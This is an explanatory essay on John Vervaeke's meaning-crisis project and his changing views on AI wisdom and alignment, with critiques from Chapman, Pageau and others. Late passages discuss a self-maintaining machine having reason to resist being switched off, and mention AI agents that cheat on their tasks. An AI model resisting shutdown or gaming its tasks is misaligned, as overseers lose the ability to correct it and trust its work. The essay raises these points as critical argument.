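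In the second half, Vervaeke uses relevance realization to explain how things come to matter to people, and the four kinds of knowing to explain why a new set of beliefs wouldn't be enough. He recommends an *ecology of practices*, a set of exercises chosen to correct one another's weaknesses. Conner lists four types: dialogue, work with the imagination, mindfulness, and movement such as tai chi. For example, someone who only meditates may become calm but quite sure of a mistaken insight, which a good partner in dialogue would question. Debate alone may make a person very good at arguing without changing anything else.

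In *Meaning in Life*, an essay written after the US election of November 2024, Stogsdill says the first lecture had been viewed more than 750,000 times. That is a large audience for a lecture on the history of philosophy, but far fewer people will have watched all fifty hours. Even Chapman, who has debated the subject with Vervaeke in public letters, recalls watching only about two episodes.

### Has anything been lost?

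Those letters ran from 19 October 2019 to 20 February 2020. Chapman, who wrote a doctoral thesis on AI and now teaches a form of Tibetan Buddhism, had been working on similar questions for years. He restated his disagreement in the conversation with Conner, published in April 2026. He thinks that people today understand meaning better than anyone before them and have lost nothing of value. He blames an idea they inherited from Plato, that real things must be perfectly definite. When people notice that meanings are vague and keep changing, they conclude that there aren't any. Chapman thinks much of life is like salting your eggs at breakfast, which poses no problem of meaning.

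Chapman concedes that people can no longer believe in grand stories such as Christianity, and that this has left many of them confused, so he and Vervaeke largely agree about what happened. In the zombie book, Vervaeke and his co-authors call an attempt to retrieve Christianity "ill-fated". But they expect meaninglessness to spread unless something takes Christianity's place, whereas Chapman thinks people are better off without a replacement.

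Chapman also asks why the practices should work now. In his view, people in the Axial Age invented them to recover a lost ease, and failed. Vervaeke has a higher opinion of the ancient practices. In the zombie book, he and his co-authors write that philosophy, which set out to heal suffering as medicine heals the body, gave the Greeks relief during the upheavals after Alexander the Great's death. Even if Chapman is right that nobody recovered the ease of the Bronze Age, a practice can help people without restoring it, much as physiotherapy can help someone who will never run again.

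Stogsdill doubts there is a general crisis. He thinks some people have longed for a deeper meaning since at least the time of the Buddha, while many others get all they need from family, work and hobbies. Rao makes a similar point as satire in *The Meaning Crisis Conspiracy*, which divides humanity into "normies", who want to go on living however miserable they are, and the "morbidly thinky".

Vervaeke accepts that part of the problem is perennial. In a conversation with Lex Fridman, he gives the example of someone who has just met the love of their life, steps into the street and is killed by a truck. Every society has faced that kind of threat. He thinks the new part is that so many people face it without a tradition to help them.

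The most striking number in Vervaeke's talks doesn't support this. In a lecture transcribed in Petersonsphere's *How the Light Gets In*, he tells a British audience that 80% of people in a 2019 national survey felt their lives were meaningless. Stogsdill traced the figure to the probiotic drink maker Yakult, which had publicized it in the tabloid *The Sun* while promoting a Japanese idea of the purposeful life.

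Stogsdill goes too far the other way, though, when he argues that the truth must be nearly the opposite because Britons rated their satisfaction with life at 7.7 out of 10 that year. People can be satisfied with their lives without finding them meaningful. In 2014 the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener compared 132 countries and found that people in rich countries were more satisfied with their lives but less likely to say that their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Part of the reason was that they were less religious. This is much better evidence for Vervaeke than the Yakult survey, but it compares countries at one time and doesn't show that meaning has declined in any of them. Most people in rich countries also said their lives had meaning.

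Some people who see a crisis describe it differently. In a conversation between Rovere and Vernon (2025), Mark Vernon says that people suffer from too many conflicting meanings, not too few. Vervaeke could accept much of this, since he thinks the West has lost a shared worldview, among other things.

### From lectures to practice

After the lectures, Vervaeke put more of his effort into teaching the practices. In December 2019 he began *Voices with Vervaeke*, a series of long conversations. He hopes these will lead to what he calls *dialogos*, in which the speakers reach an understanding that neither had at the start. This follows from his view that self-deception is hard to notice alone. In the episode *Best Synoptic Overview of the Meaning Crisis and my Work*, he is the guest and answers questions from Eric Brown, an admirer who thinks high schools should teach the 2019 lectures.

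In 2020 Vervaeke taught meditation on YouTube on weekdays, and he wrote about the classes for the magazine *Toronto Life*. In *After Socrates*, a 2023 series, he combined lectures on Socratic dialogue with exercises for viewers. Meanwhile he and Madlene Abramian were turning the 2019 lectures into two books, adding corrections, figures and a long glossary. Story Grid published the first, *Origins*, in 2024, with Mastropietro as co-author.

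The Vervaeke Foundation supports much of this work. Vervaeke sits on its board, according to the journal *Humanum*. A Podcast Mentions summary of one of his interviews gets the foundation's name wrong but describes it as a non-profit that pools money from Patreon, advertising and book sales to pay for his research and public work.

In July 2023 Vervaeke (2023) introduced the foundation's online platform, Awaken to Meaning, with Mastropietro, Ryan Barton and Taylor Barrett. He calls it a dojo, the Japanese word for a martial arts training hall. Beginners could start with undemanding sessions and move on to weekends of dialogue and *circling*, a group exercise in which people describe what they notice in themselves and each other as they talk. Mastropietro advised them to start small, because people who take on everything at once tend to give up. The platform had several price tiers, and Barton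 discussed how to keep the project solvent.

The four of them described how the practices had changed their lives. Barrett said that circling had made his relationships much richer, and Vervaeke said that the practices had kept him from deceiving himself. They are probably sincere, but they ran the platform, and people who got nothing out of circling are unlikely to end up teaching it. Vervaeke's claim is also particularly hard for him to judge, because people who are deceiving themselves don't notice it. A better test would compare people who took the courses with similar people on a waiting list, and ask both the participants and their friends whether anything had changed.

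Vervaeke used to describe his project as "a religion that's not a religion" and said he wanted to "steal the culture", as early Christianity had done in the Roman Empire. More recently he has preferred the phrase "philosophical Silk Road", meaning a route along which traditions can meet. He planned a series on this theme that would follow Neoplatonism from Europe and Zen from Kyoto and bring them together in Samarkand. At the launch of Awaken to Meaning, he and his colleagues promised a courtyard for religious and non-religious people, with no pressure to convert.

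Religious audiences have been receptive to this. He had already held two public discussions with Hamza Tsortzis for an Islamic centre in 2018 and 2019. In *Why Everything Feels Meaningless*, Standness writes approvingly about Vervaeke's conversation with the priest and poet Malcolm Guite on *Unbelievable?*, a Christian programme. In July 2025 the American public broadcaster PBS aired an interview in which Ray Suarez asked Vervaeke about finding wisdom and meaning through connections with other people.

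## From lectures on machines to a public position on AI

Vervaeke was giving public talks about AI fifteen years before ChatGPT came out. In 2007 he spoke at Café Scientifique in Toronto, where scientists meet the public, on "Humans as Endangered Species: will machines make us obsolete?" In June 2017 he joined Daniel Araya and Creig Lamb for "Humanity in a post-A.I. era", a panel hosted by the Toronto chapter of SingularityU. His CV also lists a February 2019 panel for University of Toronto alumni on people's relationship with AI.

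His argument from those years is clearest in the abstract of a lecture he gave at the university's Centre for Ethics on 30 October 2018. Vervaeke (2018) wrote in *Ethics of AI in Context* that most ethical debate about AI concerned the threat from machines or what people might owe them. He was more worried about self-deception, because the biases that come with intelligent shortcuts can strengthen one another. For example, a manager who believes that graduates of her own university make the best employees will interview more of them, remember the ones who did well, and become surer that she was right. A program that learns from her decisions will repeat the pattern on a much larger scale. So making machines more intelligent might also magnify their self-deception. Vervaeke concluded that people who try to build AGI, meaning AI that can solve problems across most domains as people do, have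 an ethical duty to cultivate wisdom, individually and as communities.

Three weeks before the lecture, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned a recruiting program that learned to mark down applications containing the word "women's". The case fits Vervaeke's worry well, but engineers can find such a fault by comparing a program's ratings, without being especially wise. Vervaeke could answer that somebody first has to care enough to check.

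### The video essay of 2023

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Vervaeke spent about three weeks preparing a response, trying out his ideas on many people, including the entrepreneur Jordan Hall. He presented it in a video essay of nearly two hours, *AI: The Coming Thresholds and The Path We Must Take* (2023), joined by Ryan Barton and Eric Foster of the Vervaeke Foundation. The essay has a scientific, a philosophical and a spiritual part. Vervaeke went through the argument again in early 2024, in Climbing Mount Sophia's *Wisdom in the Age of AI*.

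In the scientific part, Vervaeke thinks we can learn very little about intelligence from language models. He uses John Searle's distinction between weak AI, which does jobs that people used to do, and strong AI, which would really be intelligent. A cash machine, for example, replaced a bank teller, but nobody learned anything about the mind from it. Vervaeke places AGI somewhere between weak and strong AI.

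In *John Vervaeke Live Q and A*, a question session shortly before he recorded the essay, Vervaeke (2023) said that deep learning gives GPT-4 some ability to realize relevance, because it balances general patterns against particulars, one of the trade-offs in his 2012 paper. But he said GPT-4 gets most of its sense of relevance from people, who have put related words near each other in billions of sentences, organized the internet around what interests them, and rated the model's answers during training. Chimpanzees are intelligent without any of this, so he argued that GPT-4 doesn't explain their intelligence. He also said that things are only relevant *to* something that has needs, which GPT-4 doesn't have.

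Vervaeke's great fear had been that engineers would build very powerful machines before anyone understood intelligence, and he thought this was now happening. He compared this situation unfavourably with the atomic bomb.

Vervaeke took GPT-4's successes as confirmation of his theory of relevance, and its mistakes as confirmation that intelligence doesn't bring rationality. He had published versions of both claims years earlier, so this wasn't just hindsight. But it is hard to think of a result in 2023 that he would have counted as evidence against his views.

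One of his arguments was weak even then. He said that language models lack general intelligence, since they did brilliantly on law exams but wrote poor high-school philosophy essays, whereas a person's score on one test predicts their score on another. But psychologists find this pattern by comparing many people, so the proper test is to compare many models. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac compared 591 language models on 12 tests and found that models that did well on one tended to do well on the others.

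### Trade-offs and thresholds

The philosophical part is about rationality, by which Vervaeke means the ability to notice and correct one's own self-deception. A more powerful machine still has to ignore nearly everything, so it can still ignore the wrong things. It also faces trade-offs that no amount of power removes. Vervaeke mentions one from statistics, between bias and variance. When a program learns from examples to predict a number, its average squared error is:

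bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far off the predictions are on average, over all the sets of examples the program might have learned from. Variance is how much the predictions change from one set to another, and noise is what no program could predict. A program that predicts house prices from floor area alone misses the effect of location, so it has a high bias. A very flexible program fits accidental details of the particular houses it learned from, so it has a high variance. Suppose the simple program has a bias of 3 and a variance of 1, and the flexible one has a bias of 1 and a variance of 9. Leaving out the noise, the error is the square of the bias plus the variance, which is 10 for both.

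Vervaeke concludes that rational machines would have to exist in groups, and the arithmetic partly supports this. If ten of the flexible programs make independent errors, their average has the same bias but a tenth of the variance, so the error falls from 10 to 1.9. However, models that learn from much the same text are likely to share many of their mistakes. Following the philosopher Hegel, Vervaeke also thinks the members of such a group would have to recognize one another as answerable to common standards, and would need something like a culture.

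Vervaeke talks about *thresholds*, points where people will have to make a choice, rather than predicting when any of this will happen. He dismissed the popular graphs of AI progress because each followed a single variable. The Integral Stage's *Soul of A.I. #5* describes him as distrustful of both apocalyptic and utopian claims.

An early decision is whether to make machines rational at all. GPT-4 made things up and, as Vervaeke puts it, didn't care. If people decide that fixing this is too expensive, they will have to live with increasingly powerful systems that can't properly correct themselves. If they decide to fix it, Vervaeke thinks they will have to build machines that care about the truth. He also thinks that only something that makes and maintains itself can care about anything, so he doubts that there can be real artificial intelligence without artificial life.

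People would then have to decide whether to give machines bodies. Building them would take a lot of metal, energy and money, and Vervaeke and his colleagues worried that the military and the pornography industry would be the first to pay for it. He also thinks robot bodies would make the alignment problem (getting AI systems to act in line with human interests) orders of magnitude worse.

### Why not give machines our values?

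Vervaeke thinks that programming rules and values into machines won't align them. One reason, drawn from his theory of relevance, is that a machine with a rule against harming people would still have to judge what counts as harm. Another, which he gave in an interview on the physicist Brian Keating's podcast, Into the Impossible, is that a system that can reorganize itself may outgrow whatever its makers put in. Parents have the same problem, and in the end they rely on their children coming to care about right and wrong for themselves. Vervaeke admits that this doesn't always work.

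Vervaeke would rather have machines care about what is true, good and beautiful. He argues that a machine that really cared about the truth would discover that reality is far larger than its own intelligence, and that this would make it humble, perhaps even reverent. Such machines might become "silicon sages" and help people become wise too. In the 2024 conversation he summed this up as aligning machines to God rather than to us, using the word "God" in a non-theistic sense.

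Vervaeke sees three possible outcomes. The machines might become enlightened and help people do the same. They might fail, and then people would learn what is special about human beings. Or they might become enlightened and leave, like the AI in the film *Her*. He thinks this last outcome is the least likely because enlightened people have usually been compassionate.

Vervaeke also wants people to ask what it would mean for these machines to flourish *for themselves*. If a machine had to keep itself going, things could go well or badly for it, as they can for a dog but not for a hammer, which is good or bad only for whoever uses it. The machine's makers would then have to ask what they owed it as well as how to control it.

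The weak step in Vervaeke's argument is from caring about the truth to being kind. A person can care deeply about the truth and be cruel, and plenty of good scientists have built weapons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Vervaeke would say that intelligence isn't the same as caring about the truth, which is fair, but a machine could be humble about how little it knows and still have a goal that requires our electricity. His evidence about sages comes mostly from their admirers, and it concerns human beings, who all had parents and depended on other people.

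A machine that maintains itself has something to lose if people switch it off. Vervaeke's way of making machines wise would therefore give them a reason to resist us before they became wise, and he doesn't explain how to get through that period safely.

### Early objections

Most of the early responses came from Christians, partly because Vervaeke had said theology would become central again. He expects people to increasingly find their identity in their bodies and in their relation to what is ultimate, because neither fits easily into words that a machine could learn.

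Barton, who appeared in the essay, objected to it soon afterwards in the Voices with Vervaeke episode *A Courageous Response to the Theological Challenge of AI*. Vervaeke had implied that Christianity had little to offer here. Barton agreed that many Christians respond badly, for instance by finding AI in the Book of Revelation, which he pointed out has never worked as a way of predicting the future. But he thought Christianity had resources vital to teaching machines to love the truth. Vervaeke conceded that he had perhaps been a little strident. He also warned believers not to stake their faith on AI never being genuinely intelligent, because that faith would look ridiculous if machines came to do everything better than people.

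James Spencer, then president of the D. L. Moody Center, a Christian organization, accepted this warning. But in *How Should Christians Respond to AI?*, Spencer (2023) defended calling AI a tool, because the word reminds people to look at who is using it and why. He also objected to Vervaeke's request that religions put their own agendas aside for now and help restore virtue. Spencer sees sin as the basic problem, so he considers a return to virtue only a half-measure.

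Jonathan Pageau, an Orthodox Christian artist, had two objections, at least one of which doesn't depend on faith. Pageau (2024) says in *The Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* that the video essay prompted his discussion with Vervaeke and the philosopher D. C. Schindler. There he argued that greed and competition drive AI, so nobody heeds calls to slow down. His example was Elon Musk, who called AI extremely dangerous and then built his own. This is a serious problem for Vervaeke, because his argument about thresholds depends on somebody being in a position to choose. If companies cross those thresholds because their rivals might get there first, it matters much less that the essay describes the choices well.

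Pageau also denied that machines are like our children. He said that children come out of our nature, whereas we make machines, so machines can only extend some people's power or live off our minds as parasites. This argument is less convincing because it assumes that nothing people make could have a life of its own. A secular critic might instead complain that Vervaeke relies heavily on words like "emergence" and "self-making", which can label things nobody has explained yet.

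### Mentoring the machines

The comparison with children became the central idea of *Mentoring the Machines* (Coyne and Vervaeke, 2023). Shawn Coyne, the founder of Story Grid, was already preparing the book versions of Vervaeke's 2019 lectures when he saw the essay and offered to make it easier to read. *Mentoring the Machines* follows the essay's structure. Coyne does most of the storytelling, and Vervaeke handles the argument and the science.

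Vervaeke and Coyne announced that they would publish the work in four parts in 2023: Orientation in August, Origins in September, Thresholds in October and Alignment in November, with a complete edition in December. The first part, 114 pages long, came out on 30 July. Daum (2024), who interviewed them for her podcast that February, describes the work as "one book in four parts", but only two parts were out in early 2024 and Coyne was still working on Thresholds. The two published parts covered how to think about AI and where it came from, and the recommendations were still to come.

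The book's main addition is its answer to who should act. Vervaeke and Coyne don't trust governments or companies to solve the problem, and appeal to the *commons*, by which they mean ordinary people who look after each other's children and help out in a snowstorm. Coyne compares AI's arrival to a new neighbour's. People say hello, explain how things work on the street, and ask what the newcomer thinks. He thinks we need to care for the machines if we want them to care for us.

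It is hard to see what this would mean in daily life. Neighbours don't own data centres, and companies decide how to train their models. Ordinary people could press for better laws, but that would mean relying on the state again. They could also treat chatbots politely, but by Vervaeke's own account today's models don't care about anything, so they can't yet be mentored. The advice makes more sense for the people who build AI, because they can't teach a machine to notice its own self-deception if they never notice theirs. Applied to them, it is close to what he said in 2018.

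### "What AI Can Never Be"

Vervaeke returned to the subject on 30 May 2025, in a lecture of just under an hour. Vervaeke (2025), in *What AI Can Never Be*, distinguishes four things that people often confuse:

- *Intelligence* is the ability to solve many kinds of problem. It depends on anticipating what will happen and on realizing what is relevant.
- *Rationality* involves "caring about how you care". Someone who spends all evening winning an argument online may be thinking very intelligently, but it would be rational to ask why winning matters so much.
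- *Reasonableness* is different again. The psychologist Igor Grossmann, one of Vervaeke's co-authors on a 2020 paper about wisdom, has found that people call someone rational for being logical or pursuing their own interests, and reasonable for being fair and attending to the particular case. A landlord may be rational to enforce a lease to the letter and reasonable to give a sick tenant another week.
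- *Wisdom* brings a person's different selves and time scales into line. For example, it might help a student reconcile what she wants tonight with what she will want in ten years.

Vervaeke now grants that language models show forms of generalized intelligence, which is more than he allowed in 2023. He still thinks they lack a body, care, and participatory knowing, the kind that comes from having a role in a world. A model predicts text, while an animal has to anticipate what will happen to it. He concludes that the current approach to AI isn't equipped to produce consciousness, agency or true understanding.

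In his essay for *Humanum*, written in 2023 or later judging by the research it cites, Vervaeke goes further and writes as though AGI had already arrived and was changing how people work and communicate. He calls this a stage of the meaning crisis, "perhaps a worryingly late one". When he asks his students where they go for information, they hold up their phones. They are less sure where to go for knowledge, though most say science. When he asks where they go for wisdom, there is an anxious silence. He thinks Western culture came to treat knowledge as stating facts long before it built machines that state facts very well.

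This explains why a chatbot might appeal to someone with nobody wise to ask, but it doesn't show that the meaning crisis produced AI. Companies also built AI because they had cheap computing power and hoped to make money. Vervaeke also doesn't say what would come after a late stage, so it is hard to tell whether we are in one.

More recently he has talked less about raising good machines and more about protecting people. In May 2025, according to his podcast's page, Dr. John Vervaeke (2025), he and Christopher Mastropietro interviewed Andy Russell, who used to design data-driven persuasion, about how AI and social media can hijack people's minds. In April 2026 he, Guy Sengstock and Kyle Koch announced their second retreat on "Reconnecting to the Real". The podcast's listing for that spring, Dr. John Vervaeke (2026), includes the question of whether animal tracking and Socratic dialogue can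 save our personhood from the "virtual matrix" of AI.

### Could a machine ever be wise?

The title of the 2025 lecture seems to contradict what Vervaeke said in 2023, when he warned believers against saying "never" and told his viewers that he saw no long-term barrier to genuine AI. At the time, one of his former students was already working on artificial self-making systems.

The contradiction is mostly in the lecture's title. The lecture's description limits the claim to the current paradigm and includes advice to people who want wise machines to become wiser themselves, which would be odd if such machines were impossible. Vervaeke's 2024 paper with Jaeger is consistent with this, because it rules out relevance realization only for algorithms, and an artificial organism that made its own parts would be more than an algorithm. Vervaeke therefore seems to think that software alone can't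 become wise, but that a living machine perhaps could.

He has been less consistent about today's models. In 2023 he said that GPT-4 was already implementing part of relevance realization, and that what it lacked was possible and not very far away. According to the 2024 paper, a program can only simulate the process. If that is right, GPT-4 wasn't doing any of it, and adding more software wouldn't change that.

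It also isn't clear what would count as a living machine. A robot vacuum cleaner recharges itself when its battery is low, but it wouldn't qualify because it doesn't make its own parts. A factory of robots that mined metal and built all their own replacements might qualify. If it does, it is strange that wisdom should depend on making one's own parts, since a person with an artificial heart is no less wise for relying on a manufacturer.

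As of 2026, AI models have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades or longer, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Vervaeke's 2023 remark about high-school essays is badly out of date, and he was too quick to dismiss the graphs of AI progress. His contrast between predicting text and anticipating reality is also weaker for agents that run their own code and try something else when it fails.

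The proofs matter most for his view of rationality, in which correcting oneself properly requires caring about the truth. But a model can write a proof, have a computer check every line, and revise it until it passes, and the result is true whether or not the model cares. Vervaeke can reply that people built the checker and decided what was worth proving, and that no such checker exists for most problems in life, such as how to repair a marriage. His claim is therefore stronger outside mathematics and programming. AI agents that cheat on their tasks are also good evidence for his older point that intelligence doesn't guarantee rationality.

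None of these results shows whether anything matters to a machine, or whether a machine would have to be alive for anything to matter to it. A system that cared about nothing could in principle prove the same theorems. To test Vervaeke's more hopeful claim, someone would have to build a machine that maintains itself and see whether it came to care about the truth and about us.
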